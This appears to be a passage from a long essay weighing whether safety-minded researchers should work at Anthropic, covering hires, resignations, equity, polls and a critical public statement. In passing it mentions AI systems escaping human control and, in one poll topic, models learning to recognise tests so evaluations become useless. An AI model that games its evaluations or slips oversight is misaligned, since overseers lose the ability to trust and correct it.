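He also raises an objection to his own new job: most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that ignore their instructions, and a well-written constitution does nothing about those. He gives this some weight but still thought the job was worth trying, partly because he expected to learn how a frontier developer works after years of writing about it from the outside. Embedded evaluators can now learn some of this without joining the company, but they don't get to shape Claude's character.

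A commenter on the forum copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* wrote that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Its tone fits that description, but Joe Carlsmith's decision to join doesn't contradict his premises. If others will build advanced AI anyway, and his work makes one version of it somewhat safer, he can take the job and still want governments to stop everyone from building it.

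The argument is weaker when many people follow it. Each new employee may be right that one more hire barely changes the race, but several hundred of them together give Anthropic a much better team and reputation. Carlsmith considers this problem, in which one person's choice goes along with many similar choices, but he mostly relies on his intuition that some of the people he knows are right to work where they do. Someone who doesn't share that intuition will want a separate argument about the whole group.

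### What 80,000 Hours advises

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which has a reputation for sending people to Anthropic, gives conditional advice in writing. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) takes the overall view that "it's complicated", and that the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. It says some roles might be among the best available for reducing risks from AI. The charity last substantially updated the review in August 2024, when Anthropic had not yet released a model that needed ASL-3 protections and still promised to pause if its safety work fell behind.

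The 80,000 Hours job board has drawn sharper criticism than the review. The forum writer Remmelt, who thinks technical safety research at companies like Anthropic does net harm, complained that the board listed jobs that help them grow commercially. At his request, 80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had, but it kept listing others with titles like prompt engineer and IT support. Defenders say that every Anthropic job on the board had some connection to safety. The complaint and the defense could both be accurate, because almost any job at a company with a safety team has some connection to safety, and a reader who trusts the board may assume a much closer one.

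80,000 Hours seems to be growing more doubtful. Its topic archive lists an October 2026 podcast episode by Rob Wiblin called "It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work". The archive still files Anthropic under "Top-recommended organisations", though that may just be an old label. A later post calls on readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety, because companies are getting closer to leaving AI development to their own models with only a handful of people involved.

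In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls a plan that Governor Newsom released on 18 November the strongest he has seen from any government. It includes emergency shutdown powers, a cap on the computing power that companies may give to AIs doing AI research, and licensed independent evaluators with full access. If it becomes law, those evaluators will need staff with the same skills that Anthropic hires for, so safety-minded people could work there instead.

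### What outside groups lose

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of where AI safety researchers work, so claims that Anthropic employs most of the best ones rest on impressions. Carlsmith, who knows the field well, treats the concentration as real and calls it a reason to think hard before joining. He argues that people who work together come to think alike and become less willing to criticise their employer, and that the whole field suffers if one company goes wrong. He joined anyway because he thought his particular job was better done at Anthropic.

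There is some evidence that safety groups outside Anthropic are short of staff. METR is one of the few groups that can check Anthropic's claims from inside the company. By one account, it has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take about four to seven and a half years. In November, Anthropic moved a hundred or so engineers to safety work, which is probably more people than most independent safety groups employ in total.

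Anthropic's pay makes it harder for those groups to compete for staff. In late 2025 a commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. The commenter compared this with about $184,000 for Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest earner in 2023, but withdrew the comparison after learning that the figure left out many staff employed by a related company. Small non-profits probably still pay much less than Anthropic.

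Whether a new hire makes the field better off depends on what the next candidate would do, and most people with an offer know almost nothing about that candidate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana would do 10 units of useful safety work at Anthropic or 5 at an outside group. Ben, who would get the job if she refused it, would do 8 units at Anthropic or 3 at the outside group. If Ana takes the job, the total is 10 + 3 = 13. If she refuses it, the total is 5 + 8 = 13, so her choice makes no difference. But if the outside group can't afford to hire Ben, or doesn't think he is good enough, the total when Ana takes the job is only 10, which is 3 fewer than if she refused it.

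Concentrating safety researchers at Anthropic also has benefits, since they can work directly on the strongest models with many colleagues who understand the problem. One commenter thought many people who could join Anthropic could do something more ambitious elsewhere, but was glad about Carlsmith's move because the decision depends so much on the individual.

Each well-known hire also improves Anthropic's reputation. Carlsmith saw this and wrote his essay partly to show how limited his endorsement was. But the essay is very long and makes those limits clear only to the few people who read it. Journalists and job candidates are more likely to notice only that a prominent writer on AI catastrophe now works at Anthropic.

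### Whether staff can restrain the leaders

Concentrating safety-minded people at Anthropic looks much better if they can stop its leaders from doing something reckless. Frontier researchers are expensive to replace and rivals would gladly hire them, so if many of them threatened to leave, the threat would be serious. But OpenAI's staff used this power in 2023 to bring Sam Altman back rather than restrain him.

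It is hard to find a public case of Anthropic's staff forcing its leaders to be more cautious. Staff may have done so in private, and the company might have behaved worse without them. But no staff revolt stopped version 3 of the RSP, even though many employees had told outsiders to hold Anthropic to the old version.

In 2025, Carlsmith's readers noticed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views on extinction, but the company's lobbying didn't appear to reflect them. One reader suggested that staff ask the policy team whether it agreed with him and what it planned to tell legislators. That was good advice, since a year later Anthropic's head of federal affairs was explaining a draft bill weaker than the company's published proposals.

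Private resolutions to quit also do little to restrain leaders, who can't respond to a condition they have never heard of. Employees would have more influence if a group of them told management in advance what would make them leave. Capabilities researchers could make the strongest threat, since the next model would take longer without them. This is an awkward argument for having some safety-minded people in capabilities roles, but it holds only if they would actually leave, and people who have spent years on a model may find that harder than they expected.

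### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

He criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they wanted to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions.

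The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners (*Scoop*, 2026). He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh, who had left a few weeks earlier, made a similar complaint in November.

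Coxon's testimony is therefore good evidence about the mood inside Anthropic but weak evidence of misconduct. Four months is a short time to see a company cut corners, though he could compare Anthropic with OpenAI. His admission that he hadn't seen any corner-cutting makes the rest of his testimony more believable.

The post had more than 115 million views by the time of the interview, and politicians including Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders responded to it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that people had given versions of the same warning before. One difference was that Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger did so with his estimate of more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more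 concerned they are". He added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

Hubinger's figure was not extreme. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was a 10 percent chance that losing control of advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. But most of the public had never heard such an estimate from someone who was still building the technology. The writer Cal Newport was more shocked by the replies than by the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger's frankness might reassure a safety researcher who is considering a job at Anthropic, but people outside the field may reasonably wonder why anyone with that opinion would work there.

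A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised Coxon for giving up his shares but said his post could have been more valuable, noting that its main appeal was addressed to other AI researchers. Some readers added their own appeal, urging people to call their legislators. The post's effect on Anthropic is uncertain. Amodei published his call to slow the industry four days later, but he gave other reasons for it, and he had probably started work on such a large proposal before Coxon resigned.

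### Why so few people leave

Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research, resigned in February. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* he didn't specify why he was leaving. His departure directly took labour away from safety, rather than from model training as Coxon's did.

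Including Zarkesh's, there have been three well-known departures over such concerns in 2026, from a company with more than 5,000 employees. Others may have left quietly for the same reason, but even 30 departures would be less than 1 percent of its staff.

Supporters can read this as a sign that the people who know Anthropic best have confidence in it. The comparison with OpenAI supports that reading. Nolan writes that before Coxon, Anthropic had largely avoided this kind of public rebuke, most of which had been aimed at OpenAI. Staff at both companies have valuable shares and interesting work, so those attractions alone can't explain why OpenAI's staff complained more.

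Critics can answer that employees may stay even when they are very worried. If Marks is right that the most senior employees are the most concerned, some of the most worried people at Anthropic are still there. They may believe that somebody worse would replace them, or that leaving would have no effect. People who distrust the company are also less likely to join it, so its staff would look loyal even if most outside researchers thought badly of it.

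Employees can also object without resigning. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A count of resignations would miss nearly all of them. An annual anonymous survey asking staff what would make them leave would be much better evidence than the number of resignations.

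### Pay, contracts and candour

Coxon said that employees have to stay for six months before they can keep any of their shares. He left two months short of that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which could benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but he criticised OpenAI in the same post.

Carlsmith instead decided to accept his shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about his role. He grants that the shares could bias his judgement or give him interests that differ from the world's. He weighs these risks against what he could donate, and he is unusually open about his selfish reasons, which are his own security, freedom and family.

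His readers argued about whether this was wise. One thought that anyone who evaluates a model's character should first make sure they won't lose huge sums by finding it unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions, and that friends, status and wanting to keep a good job were much stronger pressures. A third person pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee's claim is plausible, but the shares could still do harm by adding to those other pressures.

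Owning shares can occasionally make a warning more persuasive. An employee who tells colleagues that a delay will cost them all money, including the speaker, may be taken more seriously than someone with nothing to lose. The public, however, is more likely to dismiss a warning from a shareholder, because many people assume that talk of extinction is a way to advertise powerful products. Coxon seems to have expected that suspicion, since he insisted in his post that the warning was "not a marketing stunt".

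Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, under which people promised not to criticise the company and couldn't tell outsiders they had done so. Carlsmith calls this bad, and thinks co-founder Sam McCandlish described the agreements misleadingly before clarifying. Anthropic has since discontinued them and no longer enforces the old ones. Silence from people who left in the early years is therefore weaker evidence of satisfaction than silence from those who leave now.

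Carlsmith negotiated his own publishing terms before he joined. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He planned to keep the communications team informally updated. He said that losing the freedom to write in practice would be a strong reason to leave. Other candidates could ask for the same arrangement, but a well-known writer is in a better position to get it than a new graduate.

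The pressure extends to people who have never worked at Anthropic. Its staff hold about $232 billion of equity, and many intend to give much of theirs away. According to one employee, the company matches donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million of shares could donate $5 million and direct a total of $20 million to charity. If 1 percent of the staff's equity went to AI safety groups, they would receive about $2.3 billion, even without matching.

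Donations from Anthropic employees could pay for much of the independent work that the field lacks. But groups hoping for this money have a reason to be polite about Anthropic years before any of it arrives, even if nobody threatens them. Some were reportedly afraid to sign a public statement. Donors could reduce this pressure by giving through funds they don't control, or by openly supporting groups that have criticised Anthropic.

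## What polls and public statements show about the community's view

If groups that hope for money from Anthropic's staff keep quiet about the company, published criticism is a poor guide to what the AI safety community thinks of it. Polls could be a better guide, but the most relevant ones had few voters, drew them from a narrow group, or covered AI companies in general. They don't show whether most of the community thinks Anthropic has done good or harm.

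### The LessWrong vote of March 2024

Soon after Anthropic launched Claude 3, LessWrong held a vote to find out what its users wanted to debate about the company. *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* contains 28 statements. Users marked whether they agreed with each one, upvoted those they wanted to read more about, and could add their own.

Two statements were directly about Anthropic's net impact. One was that "Anthropic's counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. The other was that Anthropic had, also in expectation, made superintelligence arrive sooner. A user could consistently agree with both by thinking that Anthropic did enough good to make up for bringing superintelligence closer.

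Copies of the thread preserve the wording and the comments but not the tallies, so they don't show which side had more support on either statement.

One rough result is recorded in a comment by a user who thought it was fine to release Claude 3. The user noted that this opinion had drawn a lot of agreement, and that the statement "Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk" had drawn a lot of disagreement. These responses don't necessarily show approval of Anthropic. Another participant also doubted that Claude 3 was very dangerous, but thought Anthropic had caused a lot of harm overall by driving an arms race and distorting the incentives of people who work on AI safety. This person didn't think one model made much difference to either problem. A third guessed that Claude 3 would make OpenAI release its next generation of models about three months sooner.

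The thread also shows that wording mattered. One statement was about whether Anthropic's staff had told people that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier with a product launch. A user complained that it lacked the word "meaningfully". After the writer put the word back, a participant said they had changed their vote from "no" to "yes".

Several statements were forecasts about whether Anthropic would ever pause development because of its safety evaluations. They differed in the length of the pause and the probability a voter had to give it. One participant put the chance above 10 percent if a complete halt counted and below 10 percent if it didn't. Another would not count it as a pause if Anthropic abandoned one kind of model and scaled up a different kind. These statements are hard to score even with hindsight. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run in November 2026, but Amodei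 said no incident had prompted it.

One participant turned some of the statements into prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. These markets can show how likely traders think a pause is, but not whether they are glad that Anthropic exists, since someone who considers the company a disaster may still bet that it will pause.

The comments explain the disagreement better than a tally could. One critic expected Anthropic to stop if it saw an obvious sign of danger, but thought most signs would be ambiguous. Stopping for a possible false alarm costs investors money and makes the next funding round harder to raise, so the company would be under pressure to carry on. The critic also guessed that if Anthropic were the only leading company and nobody could catch up soon, it shouldn't build larger models as fast as it does, because researchers still had a great deal to learn from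 existing ones.

Anthropic's later conduct only partly matches this prediction. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without having established that its model needed the extra protection, so it did act on an ambiguous sign. But the critic was worried about whether Anthropic would stop, and a company gives up much less by adding safeguards than by stopping.

Another commenter found it plausible, though suspicious, that Anthropic's strategy was right. They were more interested in discussing how the community could deal with the company without having to trust it than whether Anthropic had once said something misleading.

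### Polls on related subjects

*Polls on De/Accelerating AI* asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum which personal choices about AI they found acceptable, and got 27 votes. Between 67 and 74 percent thought it was okay to work at an AI company in some capacity. This figure is a range because some people voted between the marked points on the scale. About half of these accepted capabilities work, and the rest accepted only safety work. About 26 percent thought it was wrong to invest in AI, 15 percent thought it was wrong to pay for it, and 7 percent thought it was wrong to use it at all. The question was about AI companies in general, so voters had no good way to show that they would accept a job at Anthropic but not at xAI.

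In February 2026 the organisers of a small, invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed the attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. None of the published questions was about Anthropic.

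Survey respondents could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen, well below advocacy and policy. A critic could conclude that Anthropic's main contribution, technical research, is not what the field is short of. A supporter could answer that it ranks low partly because Anthropic already pays for so much of it. The attendees also wrote memos, in which they widely agreed that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight, a view that Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei could both have endorsed by the autumn.

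The summit survey drew a complaint that applies to most surveys of this kind. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, pointed them to memos by prominent members of the same circle, and presented the results as what the field's leaders believed. The commenter guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees had chosen most of the prominent memos by voting, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading any.

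In a series of polls that began in June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*) asked forum users about disputed questions in alignment, to help their research group, CaML, decide what to work on. For a second round, they also recruited a panel of 15 researchers and asked about topics including whether current AIs can suffer and whether models will learn to recognise tests so well that the results become useless. *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that the highest level of agreement in any of the forum polls, 89 percent, was on whether alignment should promote compassion, among other characteristics. People who want compassionate AI might still disagree about whether Anthropic, or anyone, should build it.

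| Poll | Who could answer | Size | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong vote, March 2024 | LessWrong users | Tallies not preserved | Anthropic, including its net impact |
| *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* | Effective Altruism Forum users | 27 votes on personal choices | AI companies in general |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | People invited to the summit | 59 published responses | Risk, timelines and priorities |
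| CaML polls, from June 2026 | Forum users; also a panel of 15 in the second round | More than 60 comments in the first round | Alignment, AI values and AI suffering |

### How far such a poll could be wrong

With 27 votes, chance alone makes a large difference. The lower figure of 67 percent corresponds to 18 people. If those 27 were a random sample of the forum's users, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be

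1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 27) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percentage points either way. The true share who accept working at an AI company could then be anywhere from about 49 to 84 percent. On the higher reading, 20 people or 74 percent, the range is about 58 to 91. The result for capabilities work is even less informative. Roughly 9 of the 27 accepted it, which is compatible with a true share of one in six or one in two. (The formula is only approximate for samples this small.)

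About 385 random answers would cut the margin of error to 5 points. But forum voters aren't a random sample, and more of them wouldn't fix that. If 40 percent of a community is angry with Anthropic, and angry people are twice as likely to vote, they will cast about 57 percent of the votes, whether 30 people vote or 3,000.

Anthropic's employees can also distort a poll's result, since many of them read the same forums. Suppose 100 people vote on whether the company has been good for the world. Thirty of them work there, and 27 of those agree. Of the 70 outsiders, 28 agree. Overall, 55 percent agree, but only 40 percent of outsiders do. Employees are part of the community and know things that outsiders don't, so it would be wrong to throw out their votes, but readers need to see the two groups' results separately.

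Votes in the LessWrong poll were also public, so people who hoped to work at Anthropic, or whose friends despised it, had a reason to vote cautiously or abstain.

The worst problem is a question that doesn't distinguish whether Anthropic is better than its rivals from whether it is good for the world. In one forum discussion, a participant guessed that if an average AI company does 100 units of harm for each dollar it spends, Anthropic does 75. They thought Anthropic made things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. Another participant thought Anthropic had done more damage than OpenAI. Both thought Anthropic's effect was negative, but they disagreed about how it compared with other AI companies. A poll that asked "Do you support Anthropic?" might well have recorded the first as a supporter.

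The LessWrong vote did better than that, with one statement on net impact and another on whether, without a law to slow everyone down, it was preferable for AIs like Anthropic's to lead over AIs like OpenAI's. This makes the loss of its tallies more unfortunate.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, organised it. CAIS's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that CAIS "joined" the coalition. But the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS, so it was more than an ordinary signatory.

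The three-sentence text accuses Anthropic of racing to build recursive self-improvement (RSI) first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It says the company uses its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". An introduction concedes that rivals are racing too, but says that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

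The website listed 92 names on the first day. By the following evening, about 430 people had signed, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) on the Swiss news site Watson. Anyone could apply to sign through a form.

The first 92 include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a Nobel laureate in economics and another in physics, three Fields medallists in mathematics, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Judging by their listed jobs, only about a quarter work mainly on AI risk. Eight of those are from three organisations that campaign on it, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI. None of the 92 lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

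Some of the signatories want opposite things. Holly Elmore runs the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Both can object to "self-serving regulation" because someone who wants strict laws can take the phrase to mean that Anthropic lobbied for weak ones, as CAIS alleges, while someone who dislikes AI laws can take it to mean that Anthropic wants rules that burden its competitors. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, presented this breadth as a strength, saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" and still recognise the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. The breadth makes the statement harder to dismiss as the work of one faction, but it also means that nobody can use the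 number of signatures to estimate how many people in AI safety oppose Anthropic.

The charges vary in strength. "Quietly" fairly describes the changes that Anthropic left out of its changelog in 2024, but not the February 2026 revision that CAIS cites, which Anthropic announced openly and Holden Karnofsky defended at length the same day. The leaked federal bill supports the charge of self-serving lobbying, while Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and its position on the Massachusetts bill weaken it. The S-1 supports the signatories' charge about racing more than Amodei's essays do.

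Amodei had already answered two of the charges in October, when he defended the new safety policy and took responsibility for the draft bill in his reply to Calvin. He has not agreed that the company is reckless.

People in the AI safety community can share most of these complaints and still dislike the statement, because it gives Anthropic no credit and doesn't compare it with other companies. That comparison matters to anyone who fears that a weaker Anthropic would mean a stronger xAI. The blogger awestover now thinks it was a mistake to have been too critical of Anthropic specifically. Shaya Zarkesh's letter, published eight days after the statement, does give the company credit, though it is in some ways more damaging because it comes from a former insider.

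Several of Anthropic's best-known critics were missing from the first 92 names, including Calvin, Oliver Habryka, Zvi Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They may have signed later or never been invited, so a missing name is no evidence that someone approves of Anthropic.

A signer's view can also be more complicated than the statement. Nate Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, signed even though he is unsure whether Anthropic's basic strategy is immoral. The next day he published an argument that its leaders don't act as their stated beliefs require. That is a narrower charge than recklessness, and it would be easier for Anthropic to address.

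### The protest on listing day

The day after the statement appeared, people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters for a ban on RSI. Such a ban would apply to every developer, so a protester didn't have to believe that Anthropic was worse than its rivals. The company was an obvious target that day because the financial press was watching it.

A protest is better evidence of how strongly some people feel than of how many agree with them. Attending took several hours on a working day and was practical only for people near San Francisco, so some who agreed couldn't come. People who were content with Anthropic had no reason to hold their own rally.

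The July letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, asked for ways to slow AI down but did not require signers to condemn their employer. An Anthropic researcher could sign it, stay at the company and still think the protesters were wrong about it. Evidently, far more insiders want the option of a slower pace than are willing to denounce a particular developer, but the two requests are too different for the numbers to indicate how many insiders privately agree with the protesters.

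### What people are said to believe in private

Hendrycks has claimed that some groups privately agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but were afraid to sign it. He is in a good position to know, since his organisation was collecting the signatures and would have heard why people refused. The fear is also plausible, given how much money Anthropic's staff may soon give to the field.

He also has a reason to make support for the statement look wider than the list of names. People who turn down a request often soften the refusal, and "I agree with you, but we can't sign" is easier to tell a colleague than "I think your letter is unfair". Some of those who said it probably meant it, but Hendrycks may not have known which. Some private criticism probably exists, but we can't tell how much without knowing how many groups he approached, how many refused and what reasons they gave.

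Such fear can also affect people who admire Anthropic, who may keep quiet if their colleagues regard the company as a betrayal. Outsiders hear less about this, perhaps because it is rarer, or perhaps because nobody has organised a statement in Anthropic's favour and then complained that some people wouldn't sign it.

Steven Adler reports that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. His report is stronger than Hendrycks's claim in one respect, because Adler was describing opinions he had heard and wasn't collecting signatures. But he used to work at OpenAI, and he doesn't say how many researchers he meant or where they work.

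The opinion he describes is also less hostile than it sounds. The most careful company in a field can still be the most likely to cause a catastrophe because it is ahead. Suppose Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of building the first dangerously powerful system, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if it does. A less careful rival has a 20 percent chance of getting there first and a 20 percent chance of disaster if it does. Anthropic then contributes 5 percentage points of risk and the rival 4, although the rival would be twice as dangerous in the same position. The researchers Adler knows could believe this and still agree with the experts who ranked Anthropic first in the AI Safety Index, and some of them might prefer Anthropic to stay ahead.

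### A survey that would answer the question

A good survey would begin with a list of the people whose views it aimed to measure. The organisers could draw the list from staff at AI safety non-profits, researchers who have recently published alignment papers, recipients of safety grants, policy specialists and the safety teams at AI companies. They would then invite people from the list at random, follow up with those who didn't reply, and publish the response rate. They would also publish the list, so that anyone who disputed the selection could see who was included.

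The list should include people who rarely attend the same events. One critic of the summit survey named several such groups, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the political and social side of AI safety, and people around Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable to racing. The report should give results for each group, and separately for Anthropic's employees, its competitors' employees, and people who own Anthropic shares or expect a donation from someone who does.

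The questions would have to keep apart the opinions that usually get mixed:

- Compared with a world in which nobody founded Anthropic, is the risk of catastrophe now higher or lower, and by roughly how many percentage points?
- If one company is going to lead the field, which would you prefer?
- Would you advise a friend to take a safety job at Anthropic? A capabilities job?
- Would the risk rise or fall if Anthropic stopped training more powerful models tomorrow and its rivals didn't?
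- What could Anthropic do in the next year that would change your answers?

Each should allow "don't know". On the first, that may turn out to be the most common honest answer.

The organisers should come from outside the field, so that nobody who might employ or fund the respondents sees their answers. For the most sensitive questions they could use randomised response, a technique that protects people even from the pollster. Each person rolls a die in private. On a one they answer "yes" whatever they think, on a six they answer "no", and on any other number they tell the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere, but the overall share is easy to recover. If a fraction *p* of people truly hold the opinion, the expected share of "yes" answers is

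1/6 + (2/3) × *p*.

So if 40 percent answer "yes" to "Has your organisation held back criticism of Anthropic for fear of losing money?", the true figure is about 35 percent. The technique increases the margin of error by half, so 385 answers would give a margin of about 7.5 points instead of the usual 5, which is still far better than guessing from who signed a letter.

Repeating the survey every year with the same wording would help. If someone had run it in January 2026 and again that March, the results would show whether the new version of the safety policy made respondents trust Anthropic much less, and which respondents.
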